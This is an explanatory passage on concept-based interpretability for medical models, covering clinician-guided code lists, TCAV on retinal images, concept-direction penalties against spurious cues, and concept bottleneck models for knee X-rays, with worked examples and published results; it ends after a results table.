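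### A concept as a list of codes

Each concept is a list of codes, and a patient has the concept if any code on the list appears in the record. Let xᵢ be the count of code i, and let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if code i is on the list for concept j and 0 otherwise. Then:

cⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Aᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

ŷ = σ(Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ + b)

The expert can read both g (the first line) and f (the second line). The function f is an ordinary logistic regression. It adds up the weights wⱼ of the concepts that are present, adds a constant b (the bias), and turns the total into a probability with σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

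Medical researchers already define conditions in much this way, but they write the lists by hand. *PHEONA* (2025) describes a long COVID project in which a clinician spent several weeks reviewing 6,569 entries for 151 symptoms. Labelling patients instead of codes is also slow, because someone has to read each patient's chart.

### Accept or reject

The clinician begins by naming one code for each concept, such as "generalised anxiety" for anxiety. This is easy compared with remembering every relevant drug and procedure. The algorithm then works on one concept at a time and makes a fixed number of proposals, ten in the main experiments. Each proposal has three steps:

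1. The algorithm tries adding each remaining code to the list and measures how accurate the predictions would be. It shortlists the best codes, up to 5% of all features, or about 49 codes.
2. From the shortlist, it proposes the code that the clinician seems most likely to accept.
3. The clinician accepts or rejects the code. If the clinician accepts, the code joins the list and the algorithm refits the weights. If not, the list stays the same.

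The second step relies on the clinician's earlier answers. It assumes that people treat similar codes alike, and it measures the similarity J of two codes by how far they appear in the same patients' records, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Let aᵢ be 1 if the clinician accepts code i and 0 if not. A shorter version of the paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, gives the probability of each answer as proportional to:

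exp(−½ Σᵢ′ J(i, i′)(aᵢ − aᵢ′)²)

The sum runs over the codes i′ the clinician has already judged. Suppose a new code has a similarity of 0.4 to an accepted code and 0.1 to a rejected one. Accepting it would conflict only with the rejection, which gives exp(−0.05), or 0.95. Rejecting it would conflict only with the acceptance, which gives exp(−0.2), or 0.82. The probability of acceptance is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.82), or about 54%. The algorithm only needs to rank the codes, so small differences are enough.

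Lage and Doshi-Velez used a toy example with 10,000 artificial records to show why the algorithm needs both scores. The target concept has two pairs of codes, A1 and A2, and B1 and B2. The codes within a pair nearly always occur together, but the two pairs are unrelated, just as type I and type II diabetes are both diabetes but affect different patients. A different concept, with codes C1 and C2, has the same effect on the outcome. The user starts the list with A1, and the algorithm can make four proposals.

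An algorithm that uses only similarity proposes A2, which the user accepts. It then has to guess between B1 and C1, which are equally unlike anything on the list. An algorithm that uses only prediction proposes B1, then C1 and C2, which predict just as well but belong to the other concept. Its fourth and last proposal is B2, so it never proposes A2. The combined method also proposes C1, but after the user rejects it, the method avoids the similar C2 and has enough proposals left to complete the list.

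Concept accuracy, the share of cases in which the learned list correctly indicates whether a concept is present, was 0.994 for the combined method, 0.978 for prediction alone and 0.892 for similarity alone. The accuracy of the final predictions was 0.990, 0.966 and 0.858, respectively.

### One patient in the published model

The shorter version includes a model built from a psychiatrist's live answers, with every weight except the bias.

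| Concept | Weight | Codes on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 0.704 | Other insomnia; trazodone |
| Anxiety | 0.589 | Generalised anxiety; unspecified anxiety; lorazepam; clonazepam; alprazolam |
| Overweight | −0.231 | Unspecified obesity; other hyperlipidaemia (raised blood fats); glucose test; type II diabetes (two codes); glyburide (a diabetes drug) |

An invented patient has one prescription for trazodone, two for lorazepam and one code for type II diabetes. All three concepts are present, so the score is 0.704 + 0.589 − 0.231 + b = 1.062 + b, where b is the bias. For any value of b, the patient's odds of getting an antipsychotic are e^1.062, or about 2.9, times those of a patient with none of the concepts. If b were −0.5, the probability would be 64% for this patient and 38% for a patient with none of the concepts.

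The result depends on the threshold. In the paper's text, a concept is present when the sum of its counts is at least 1, but in the figure showing the model, the threshold is "> 1". Under the stricter rule, only the anxiety concept would be present for this patient, and the odds would be 1.8 times the baseline instead of 2.9.

A psychiatrist can now comment on three weights instead of 989. The negative weight for "overweight" is plausible, because several atypical antipsychotics cause weight gain and doctors may avoid prescribing them to patients who are already overweight. But this patient is not recorded as overweight, and the concept is present only because of the diabetes code.

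### What the psychiatrist found easy and hard

The psychiatrist who gave the answers had evaluated machine-learning models before, and worked over a video call using a simple text interface. The psychiatrist and the researchers had agreed on the three concepts beforehand. The system made ten proposals for each concept, and the final lists contain the three starting codes and ten others.

The psychiatrist said most decisions were "almost instantaneous because it fits a mental model". Some proposals followed sensibly from earlier answers. For example, the system proposed lorazepam after the psychiatrist accepted clonazepam, a drug of the same class. Many proposals for insomnia were irrelevant, including "other dyschromia", a disorder of skin colour, but the psychiatrist expected the system to explore and didn't mind.

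The difficult codes were clearly related to a concept but perhaps not closely enough to count as part of it. The psychiatrist mentioned group psychotherapy for the concept "anxiety" and type II diabetes for "overweight". Many people with type II diabetes are overweight, but many are not, and the interface allowed only yes or no as an answer.

One expert answered the interview questions quickly, but it is unclear whether the resulting concepts were accurate. The researchers had no independent record of which patients had insomnia or anxiety, and they reported the model's accuracy only on its training data.

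### Accuracy with simulated answers

All the other results come from a simulated clinician, a program that accepted a proposed code if it was on the concept's list. The first author wrote these lists with advice from a psychiatrist. Lage and Doshi-Velez used four concepts: anxiety, addiction, female gender, and hospital or emergency visits. The shorter version added insomnia, older age and overweight, and the algorithm also chose each concept's threshold, between 1 and 20. The table therefore separates the two sets of results. Where the shorter version tested two variants of a method, the table gives both in the same order.

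| Method | Prediction, 4 concepts | Concepts, 4 concepts | Prediction, 7 concepts (shorter version) | Concepts, 7 concepts (shorter version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject codes | 0.606 | 0.778 | 0.604 | 0.811 |
| Label patients | 0.581 | 0.598 | 0.620; 0.575 | 0.548; 0.634 |
| Topic model | 0.611 | 0.648 | 0.604; 0.607 | 0.698; 0.714 |
| Logistic regression on a few codes | 0.588 | – | 0.621 | – |
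| Neural network | 0.635 | – | 0.633 | – |
| Random forest | 0.670 | – | 0.670 | – |

In the "label patients" method, the simulated expert said whether a concept applied to particular patients, and a classifier learned from those labels. In another method, a topic model grouped codes that tend to occur together, and the expert accepted or rejected codes as markers of a group. Accepting or rejecting codes gave the highest concept accuracy in both versions, by about 0.13 and 0.10 over the next best method. Each method could use the same number of expert answers, although judging a patient takes longer than judging a code.

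However, the test favours the accept-or-reject method. The "true" concepts were lists of codes, which is what this method learns, while the other methods could only approximate them. No one checked the lists against patients' actual conditions, and such lists can miss many people. *Phecoder* (Bennett, Tomasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of three hand-made lists for suicide attempts, in which the lists found only 31% to 56% of the cases identified by a survey.

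Combining the two scores also helped much less than in the toy example. In the shorter version, prediction accuracy was 0.604 with both scores, 0.606 with prediction alone and 0.601 with similarity alone, and concept accuracy was almost the same for all three. The difference was clearer in how many proposals the simulated clinician accepted out of a possible 70, which was about 20 with both scores, 7 with prediction alone and 30 with similarity alone. A real clinician might lose patience with prediction alone, since about nine in ten of its suggestions would be wrong.

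The two versions differ on how much work the method saves. Lage and Doshi-Velez report that, for some concepts, a user who picked relevant codes at random would need about 50 to match the method's predictions. In the shorter version, four codes per concept were enough.

*Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality* (Elshawi and Al-Mallah, 2022) adapted the procedure to explain another model's predictions. They trained a random forest to predict the risk of death for 34,212 patients who had taken a treadmill test, then built a small concept model around each patient to imitate the forest. Concept accuracy was 98% with seven proposals for each of five concepts, compared with 85% when patients were labelled instead. However, the data had only 43 attributes, so seven proposals covered a large part of them. The answers were also again simulated.

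They also tested whether concepts help people notice a fault. They altered the data so that diabetes, diabetes drugs and insulin all appeared to *lower* the risk of death. All 25 postgraduate students with valid responses spotted the fault when they saw the model's concepts, compared with 80% when they saw single attributes. The students had only basic medical knowledge, so the result may not hold for clinicians.

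### The cost in accuracy

Lage and Doshi-Velez's concept model was right for 60.6% of patients and the random forest for 67.0%. Guessing would be right for 50%. The gap between the models was wider in a second task, predicting restaurants' ratings from the words in their reviews, where the concept model was 78.0% accurate and the random forest 93.5%.

Some of this loss occurs because the concept model can use only what the four concepts capture, while a random forest can use any of the 989 codes. Some also comes from the clinician's rejections, whose effect is isolated by a test in the shorter version. When the program accepted every proposal, prediction accuracy rose from 0.604 to 0.648, but concept accuracy fell from 0.811 to 0.634. The extra codes did not belong to the concepts, so a weight labelled "anxiety" would no longer have been about anxiety.

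It is less clear whether concepts predict worse than a simple model of a few raw codes. Lage and Doshi-Velez's concepts scored 0.606, compared with 0.588 for such a model. In the shorter version of the paper, a logistic regression on nine codes scored 0.621 and the seven concepts scored 0.604, although the text describes the concept model as better on the psychiatric data. With 61 codes, the logistic regression reached 0.641.

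Lage and Doshi-Velez suggest reducing the loss by allowing more flexible definitions or by starting from concepts that predict the outcome better. More flexible definitions would be harder for a clinician to check. Starting from better predictors is safer, but the clinician may not know which concepts those are.

### When a sensible code makes a concept worse

Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that a user may accept a code that seems to fit but makes the concept less accurate. The glucose test on the "overweight" list could be an example, since doctors test overweight patients for diabetes but also test many others.

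Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients are overweight, and that the obesity codes identify 150 of them and nobody else. A concept built from these codes classifies 850 patients correctly. Adding the glucose test brings in 50 more overweight patients and 100 patients who are not overweight. The concept now identifies more of the overweight patients, but it classifies only 800 patients correctly. Adding a code improves accuracy only if more than half of the patients it brings in have the condition.

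The clinician can't see that share. The question on the screen is only about meaning, namely whether a glucose test has to do with being overweight. A system could help by showing how many patients the code would add, along with a few of their records. The form of the definition makes such mistakes hard to undo because no code can count as evidence *against* a concept, so with a fixed threshold a new code can only add patients.

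Bennett and colleagues show how much these borderline decisions matter. Their program ranks 67,632 diagnosis codes by how closely their descriptions match the meaning of a condition's name. A clinician then rated the top-ranked codes for six psychiatric conditions as relevant, possibly relevant or not relevant. The researchers counted the matching patients in a large database of US veterans and compared the totals with those from standard hand-made lists.

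Using only the relevant codes hardly changed the median number of patients. Adding the possibly relevant codes roughly doubled it and increased the number of men with eating disorders 13- to 20-fold. A yes-or-no interface forces the clinician to classify each possibly relevant code as either relevant or irrelevant, so the same expert could produce two very different concepts.

Only one clinician rated the codes, and another might have rated them differently. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four experienced clinicians rated 30 machine-written names for patterns in intensive-care data. Each clinician's average score was between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5, but they often disagreed about individual names. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.11 to 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A common cause of disagreement was a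 name that was too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" when the kind of shock could not be determined from the data.

### Ready-made groups and language models

A practitioner could avoid the questions by using a medical ontology, a catalogue that already sorts codes into groups. In *xMICD*, Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026) tested several such groupings of diagnosis codes on 418,490 emergency visits. Features that recorded only whether a patient had any code in a group generally predicted worse than the raw codes, because they don't distinguish mild from severe forms of a disease.

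Vatiwutipong and colleagues recovered most of the loss by using degrees of similarity instead of yes-or-no values. They computed each code's similarity to a typical code from every group, then rescaled the results so that the closest group gets 1 and the most distant gets 0. If a diabetes code has a similarity of 0.9 to the diabetes group, 0.6 to obesity and 0.3 to the most distant group, its value for obesity is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5. A patient's value for a group is the highest among the patient's codes.

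The patient in this example scores 0.5 for obesity without having an obesity code. Vatiwutipong and colleagues warn that such a value is neither a probability nor a measure of severity, which makes it hard for a clinician to give feedback on it. They judged readability against a list of criteria and did not test it with clinicians. A catalogue of diagnoses also contains no drugs, so it can't be used to link lorazepam to anxiety.

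Language models can work across drugs, diagnoses and procedures, but they do badly when they have to recall codes from memory. In *Retrieve, Then Classify*, Mukherjee, Shu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the names of medical concepts and asked for the matching codes. Of the codes it returned, 48.6% did not appear in the collection of expert-made lists used for the test. Its F1 score, which combines the share of returned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that it returns, was 0.105 out of 1 overall and 0.003 for lists of medications.

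Models do much better when they choose codes from a list. *RASC+* (Mukherjee, 2026) first collected about 790 candidate codes per concept from similar existing lists, neighbouring codes in the catalogues and matching descriptions, then had GPT-5 select the ones that belonged. Across 3,744 concepts, the F1 score was 0.549. On average, 62.5% of the codes GPT-5 selected were on the experts' list, and it selected 61.3% of the codes on that list. Newer models may do better, but 27% of the correct codes were missing from the candidates, so no model could have selected them.

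These scores measure agreement with existing lists, and no clinician corrected the results. At this level of accuracy, a clinician would still need to review each code. But a language model could improve the proposals in Lage and Doshi-Velez's procedure by comparing codes by meaning as well as by how often they occur together, which would make it unlikely to suggest a skin disorder for insomnia.

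Clinicians did take part in a project that built concepts from doctors' notes instead of codes. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about a patient, answer them from the notes and fit a simple weighted model. After each round, a team that included a clinician spent one to two hours reviewing the results and changing the instructions.

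One model predicted which children with a head injury would be diagnosed with a brain injury. In the first round it relied on "brain bleed", which doctors usually learn about only from a scan. The team discovered that many of the children had arrived from another hospital with the diagnosis already made, and removed those children from the data. Asking experts only to accept or reject "brain bleed" would not have revealed this, because a brain bleed is obviously part of the concept of a brain injury.

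Another model predicted kidney damage after surgery. After the first round, the team noticed that its instructions had limited the language model to questions about the patient, leaving out the type of operation. Once the language model also considered the operation and looked for more specific risk factors, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. The team then asked for definitions with examples, because clinicians might interpret vague concepts differently. "High-risk surgery", for instance, was defined as major abdominal surgery or an expected blood loss of more than 500 millilitres. The AUC rose to 0.73 on patients from the same period, but on later patients it fell from 0.77 to 0.76.

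## Eye scans: testing a trained network for a doctor's concepts

A network that grades photographs of the retina works with pixels and thousands of internal activations. Unlike medical codes, these activations don't come with readable descriptions, so a doctor has no list to accept or reject. But an eye doctor can easily pick out photographs that show a particular lesion. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses sets of examples like these to build the mapping g for an already trained network. Its method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), measures how the score of a class responds to a concept, without changing the network.

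### A direction among the activations

For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", the method has five steps:

1. Collect images that show stripes, and a set of random images. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 examples.
2. Run all the images through the network and record the activations at one layer. Each image x becomes a list of numbers, a(x).
3. Fit a linear classifier that uses these numbers to separate the striped images from the random ones.
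4. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images. Scaled to length 1, this vector v is the concept direction.
5. Compute, for each zebra image, whether the zebra score rises when the activations move slightly along v.

The fifth step uses a derivative, the sensitivity S of class k to the concept:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(a(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of class k)

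Here hₖ is the part of the network that turns the chosen layer's activations into a score for class k. Its gradient gives how fast that score changes with each activation, and the dot product of the gradient with v gives the rate of change along the concept direction.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). For four zebra images, the gradients are (2, −1), (1, 1), (−2, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The sensitivities are 0.4, 1.4, −0.4 and 0.7. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

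The TCAV score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 1.4. A high score means that the concept shifts the prediction in the same direction in most images, but the shift may be small, so a doctor who reads 0.9 as "very important" may be misled. If the class score is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, the gradient is the same for every image, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

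Any set of images yields some direction, even a set with nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected of a direction with no consistent effect. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues instead compare the scores with those of directions fitted to random images. Even a very small effect can pass such a test. For example, if the scores of 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 passes easily.

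Kim and colleagues also tested the method on a task where they could check the answer. They trained four networks on photographs with printed captions, using a different share of wrong captions for each network. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people looked at heatmaps from two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

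### The doctor's objection

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness but is treatable. The network in the study graded it from level 0 (none) to level 4 (proliferative, the most severe). Doctors choose a level by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment.

At level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors link to that level and low for a sign with no diagnostic value there. At level 1, the mild form, the score was high for microaneurysms, as it should be, but also fairly high for HMA, a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. The network often graded level 1 patients as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted the model to give HMA less importance for level 1.

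This is feedback about how important a concept should be for one class. TCAV measures a concept's influence on a model's predictions but can't change it, so Kim and colleagues had no way to act on the feedback. They did not test whether following the doctor's advice would reduce the errors.

The connection between the score and the errors is also less clear than it seems. If HMA raises the level 1 score, that effect alone would push predictions for patients with HMA towards level 1, but the observed error goes the other way. Perhaps the network barely distinguishes HMA from microaneurysms, so both directions get a high score at level 1. Kim and colleagues tried to separate related signs by using images of the other signs as counterexamples, but this may not have been enough. A practitioner would want to check whether the network confuses the two signs before changing the model.

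### From pixels to directions

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, supply the missing step with a penalty on the sensitivity itself. It follows from the loss of Ross and colleagues, which squares the gradient at each pixel that an expert has marked as irrelevant. For a single marked pixel j, and with F as the output whose gradient the loss penalises, their term is:

(∂F/∂xⱼ)² = (∇F · eⱼ)²

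The vector eⱼ has a 1 at pixel j and zeros everywhere else, so the derivative for one pixel is just the rate of change along one particular direction. Dreyer and colleagues replace the pixels with the activations of a layer, and eⱼ with the concept direction v:

L = (∇ₐ[m · h(a(x))] · v)²

Here h is the list of scores for all the classes, and m sets which of them are penalised. If m is 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, the penalty is the square of the sensitivity S(x) for that class. The practitioner adds this penalty, multiplied by a strength λ, to the ordinary loss and trains the network a little further.

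With a concept direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, 1), the concept-level penalty is (1.2 + 0.8)² = 4. Marking both activations as irrelevant in the older loss would give a penalty of 2² + 1² = 5, which reaches zero only if the model ignores both activations. The concept-level penalty is also zero at a gradient of (0.8, −0.6), because 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the model can keep using both activations as long as their effects cancel along the concept direction.

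The layers up to the chosen one must stay frozen during this training. Otherwise the network could change how it represents the concept, and v would no longer point to it.

Setting m to 1 for level 1 only would fit the doctor's request well, because it would reduce the influence of HMA on the level 1 score and still let HMA count as evidence for level 2. Dreyer and colleagues tested this kind of correction on everyday photographs, where a printed timestamp had become a cue for the tench, a fish. After they applied a penalty to the tench score alone, the network still recognised digital clocks and other timestamp-related objects as well as before. Two older methods that change the activations for all classes at once made it worse at recognising them. However, a strong penalty would remove an influence that the expert only wanted to reduce, as with the lawyer's comment about "limited importance".

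### Results on medical images

Dreyer and colleagues tested the penalty on two medical tasks with cues they added themselves. The first task was to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, in five age ranges. The researchers brightened 20% of the training images in one range. The second task was to distinguish eight kinds of skin lesion. The researchers hid a text message in the last bits of the pixel values in 8% or 12.5% of the melanoma images, a change people can hardly see.

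The table shows the accuracy in percent, first on clean test images and then on test images that all contain the cue.

| Task and network | No correction | Penalty on pixels | Penalty on the concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, VGG-16 | 78.8; 49.8 | 78.8; 49.8 | 78.8; 77.7 |
| Bone age, ResNet-18 | 75.1; 46.3 | 74.5; 47.9 | 71.1; 74.2 |
| Bone age, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2; 44.3 | 78.4; 49.6 | 77.6; 70.3 |
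| Skin lesions, VGG-16 | 76.2; 34.9 | 76.7; 42.8 | 74.3; 57.0 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 81.8; 56.8 | 78.7; 61.1 | 78.5; 71.2 |
| Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2; 62.9 | 83.1; 68.7 | 78.7; 75.6 |

The concept penalty raised accuracy on images with the cue by 13 to 28 percentage points, while the pixel penalty raised it by at most 8. The pixel penalty could do little here because brightness and hidden messages, like the colour of the digits in Stammer and colleagues' example, occupy the same pixels as the features the model should use. On two other tasks, where the cue had a definite place in the image, the pixel penalty helped more.

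The correction lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 5.5 points. Dreyer and colleagues attribute such losses to the cue and useful concepts overlapping in the activations, so the penalty suppresses some of both. The correction made training VGG-16 take about 20% longer than usual, compared with about 73% longer for the pixel penalty, which needs gradients all the way back to the image.

These conditions are favourable because the researchers knew exactly which training images contained the cue, and the cue had no medical meaning. HMA is harder to isolate because it is a real lesion that often appears together with other real lesions.

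### One direction for detecting, another for correcting

The direction that best detects a concept is often a poor one to penalise. Suppose a network has two activations. The first equals the image's brightness, plus 1 if a band-aid is present, and the second equals the brightness alone. A classifier can detect band-aids perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its direction is (1, −1), scaled to length 1. But adding a band-aid changes only the first activation, so the true direction for the band-aid concept is (1, 0).

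Suppose the model's score is the sum of the two activations. A band-aid raises this score by 1, but the sensitivity along the classifier's direction is 0 because the gradient is (1, 1) and its two parts cancel in that direction. TCAV would measure no influence, and the penalty would not change the model.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) recommends the difference of means instead, the average activations for images with the concept minus the average for images without it. In the band-aid example, this gives the correct (1, 0) as long as both sets are equally bright on average. Dreyer and colleagues compared directions for VGG-16 with the actual change in activations after they added a cue. The cosine similarity was over 0.9 for a direction of this kind and below 0.6 for those from classifiers. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a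 right angle.) *ConEx* (2026) also uses the difference of means, because that method is robust.

Pahde and colleagues found that classifiers are still better at detecting whether an image contains the concept. A practitioner may therefore need two versions of a concept, one for showing the expert where it occurs and one for changing the model.

They also applied the correction to real band-aids in photographs of skin lesions. For VGG-16, the share of attribution on the band-aid fell from 51% to 31% with the difference of means, but only to 46% with a standard classifier. The share hardly changed in two other networks, which had relied little on band-aids to begin with, and neither became more accurate on images with band-aids.

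### Concepts that occur together

The difference of means, however, includes any other average difference between the two groups of images. If the images with band-aids are also brighter by 1 on average, it gives (2, 1) instead of (1, 0), and a penalty along (2, 1) would also suppress the use of brightness.

Nicolson and colleagues showed this kind of overlap with artificial images of coloured shapes. In one version of the data, only triangles could be red. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and shape. The network classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles correctly, so it probably did not use colour for this class. "Red" still got a high TCAV score, because its direction also partly represented "triangle".

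A concept can also overlap with the diagnosis. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer network on images without any microscope artefact, then inserted one into test images, more often in melanomas than in other lesions. The network could not have learned to rely on the artefact, yet scores based on concept directions stayed high, whether the direction came from a classifier or from a method like the difference of means. When most examples of a concept are melanomas, its direction points partly towards melanoma, so the melanoma score rises along it.

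Rane and colleagues propose a measure that considers all the concepts together, splitting the variation in a layer's activations into a share for each concept, a share for the diagnosis and an unexplained remainder. Where two concepts overlap, the stronger one gets the variation they share. The measure gave the unseen artefact less than 1% in the last two layers, and up to 43% in networks that had learned to use it. A large remainder can also be a sign that the expert's list lacks an important concept. But the measure only tests a model, and a practitioner would still need a direction to correct the model.

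A precaution that takes less work is to draw both sets of examples from the same diagnosis. Dreyer and colleagues did this, comparing melanomas with the hidden message to melanomas without it. For HMA, a practitioner could compare level 2 patients with and without the lesion.

The images without the concept matter as much as those with it. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a direction can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of these images. Nicolson and colleagues had this problem with a melanoma network and 12 clinical signs that experts had labelled. With random images as counterexamples, the classifiers for these signs were only 50% to 65% accurate. With images that the experts had marked as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but the directions for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels,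 became similar.

To see how this can happen, suppose the average activations are (2, 1) for regular vessels, (2, −1) for irregular vessels and (0, 0) for no visible vessels. Subtracting the "no vessels" average from each of the others gives the directions (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6 because both mostly represent "has visible vessels". If the counterexamples are instead an equal mix of all three groups, the similarity is −0.38, as expected for opposites.

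The TCAV scores in the melanoma study still looked sensible with both kinds of counterexample. Irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, but Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of scores could be trusted. An expert's agreement with a score is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents the right concept.

### Layers and repeated runs

A practitioner also has to choose which layer to test, and the result can depend on that choice. Nicolson and colleagues found that, in the artificial images, the concept "cross" appeared to raise a class's score at one layer and lower it at the next. In the melanoma network, a ruler seemed to count towards melanoma at one layer and against it at another, although the ruler classifiers at the two layers were almost equally accurate.

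Layers rarely disagreed completely on whether a concept helps or hurts a class. Nicolson and colleagues rated their agreement from 0, for an even split, to 1, when all layers agree. The average was 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for photographs, but 23% of the ratings for the artificial images and 14% of those for photographs were 0.5 or lower. The researchers recommend testing several layers.

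Part of the disagreement arises because a layer can contain information that the model later ignores. Rane and colleagues found the microscope artefact in the early layers of both the clean network and one that had learned to use it, because the artefact was visible in the test images. The clean network filtered it out only in the later layers. Dreyer and colleagues placed their penalty at the last convolutional layer, near the output, but consider the best choice of layer an open question.

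Results can vary even at a single layer, because each run draws different random images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a practitioner may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the direction is inversely proportional to the number of random images, so using ten times as many images cuts the variance to a tenth.

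The TCAV score doesn't always become more stable in the same way. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero. A tiny change in direction can flip the sign of that sensitivity, which changes whether the image counts as positive. If 40 of 100 images are clearly positive, 40 clearly negative and 20 close to zero, the score can fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, however precise the direction is.

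The best use of a fixed number of random images therefore depends on the purpose. For a penalty, which needs a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random images as possible in one run. For a TCAV score, they recommend averaging many smaller runs. Different methods gave similar directions in their tests but not in those of Pahde and colleagues, so the gap between methods probably depends on the data. A stable direction can still be inaccurate. If the examples of a lesion all come from severe cases, more random images will produce the same misleading direction more reliably.

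### Concepts from patches of images

To use TCAV, someone has to collect examples of every concept, and the method can only test concepts that somebody thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) reduced this work by letting an algorithm propose the concepts. Its method, ACE, cuts about 50 images of one class into patches at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 patches per image. It enlarges every patch to full image size, runs it through the network and groups patches with similar activations. It then discards patches that fit their group badly and computes a TCAV score for each group.

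Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of everyday photographs. About 30 people tried to pick the odd one out among six image patches, and succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% with hand-labelled concepts. But when participants described a group in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. A practitioner who plans to ask experts whether a concept should count would first have to make sure that they agree on what the concept is.

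The groups can reveal cues that nobody thought to test. For photographs of basketball, the most important group showed players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them.

ACE has limits for medical images. It only finds concepts that occupy a particular part of the image, so it would probably miss a change in overall brightness. It also discards patches that occur in only a few images, so it could miss a rare lesion. A group of patches with similar activations may also mean nothing to a person, so *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lets users define the concepts by labelling patches. A small network learns from the labels and scores the remaining patches, and the user then corrects its confident mistakes. This took fewer labels than choosing patches at random.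 Sparse autoencoder latents also avoid the need to collect examples, because they are directions learned from the activations alone.

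## Knee X-rays: a model trained to predict radiologists' concepts first

TCAV and similar methods look for a doctor's concepts in a network that learned only to predict a diagnosis and may not represent those concepts clearly. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks to predict the concepts first and then make the final prediction from those concepts alone. Their medical example is grading knee osteoarthritis, a disease that wears away the joint. If the network wrongly predicts a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that value and the network recomputes the grade.

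### Ten concepts and a grade

The data come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 X-rays of single knees from 4,172 patients. Radiologists had given each knee a Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the standard measure of severity on X-rays. The scale normally runs from 0 to 4, but the team merged the two lowest grades, leaving grades 0 to 3.

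The radiologists had also scored 18 signs of the disease, and the team kept ten of them as concepts. Four are bone spurs on the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and shin bone, four are sclerosis (hardened bone) in the same places, and two are narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. The other eight signs, such as cysts, were absent from at least 95% of the training images. The network couldn't learn them from so few examples, and including them made the grades less accurate.

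The function g is an image network that turns the X-ray into ten numbers, one for each concept. The function f is a small three-layer network that turns those ten numbers into a grade. The ten numbers form the "bottleneck" because they are the only information about the X-ray that f receives.

### Three ways to train the model

Let xᵢ be an X-ray, cᵢⱼ the radiologist's score for concept j, and yᵢ the grade. L_C and L_Y measure the errors in the concepts and the grade, and for the knees both are squared errors. The three methods minimise different sums:

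Independent: Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) for g, and Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ) for f

Sequential: the same sum for g, then Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) for f, with g fixed

Joint: Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)] for f and g together

In independent training, f learns from the radiologists' scores but is then applied to g's predictions. In sequential training, f learns from g's predictions and can adapt to their errors. In joint training, g can also adapt to f, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes concept values that differ from the radiologists' scores. With λ = 0.01, a squared error of 1 in a concept adds only 0.01 to the loss, so the network can distort that concept whenever doing so reduces the grade's loss by more than 0.01.

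The table gives the root mean square error on test images. The researchers rescaled the concepts to a standard deviation of 1, so always predicting a concept's average would give an error of about 1.

| Model | Error in the grade | Error in the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint (λ = 1) | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 |

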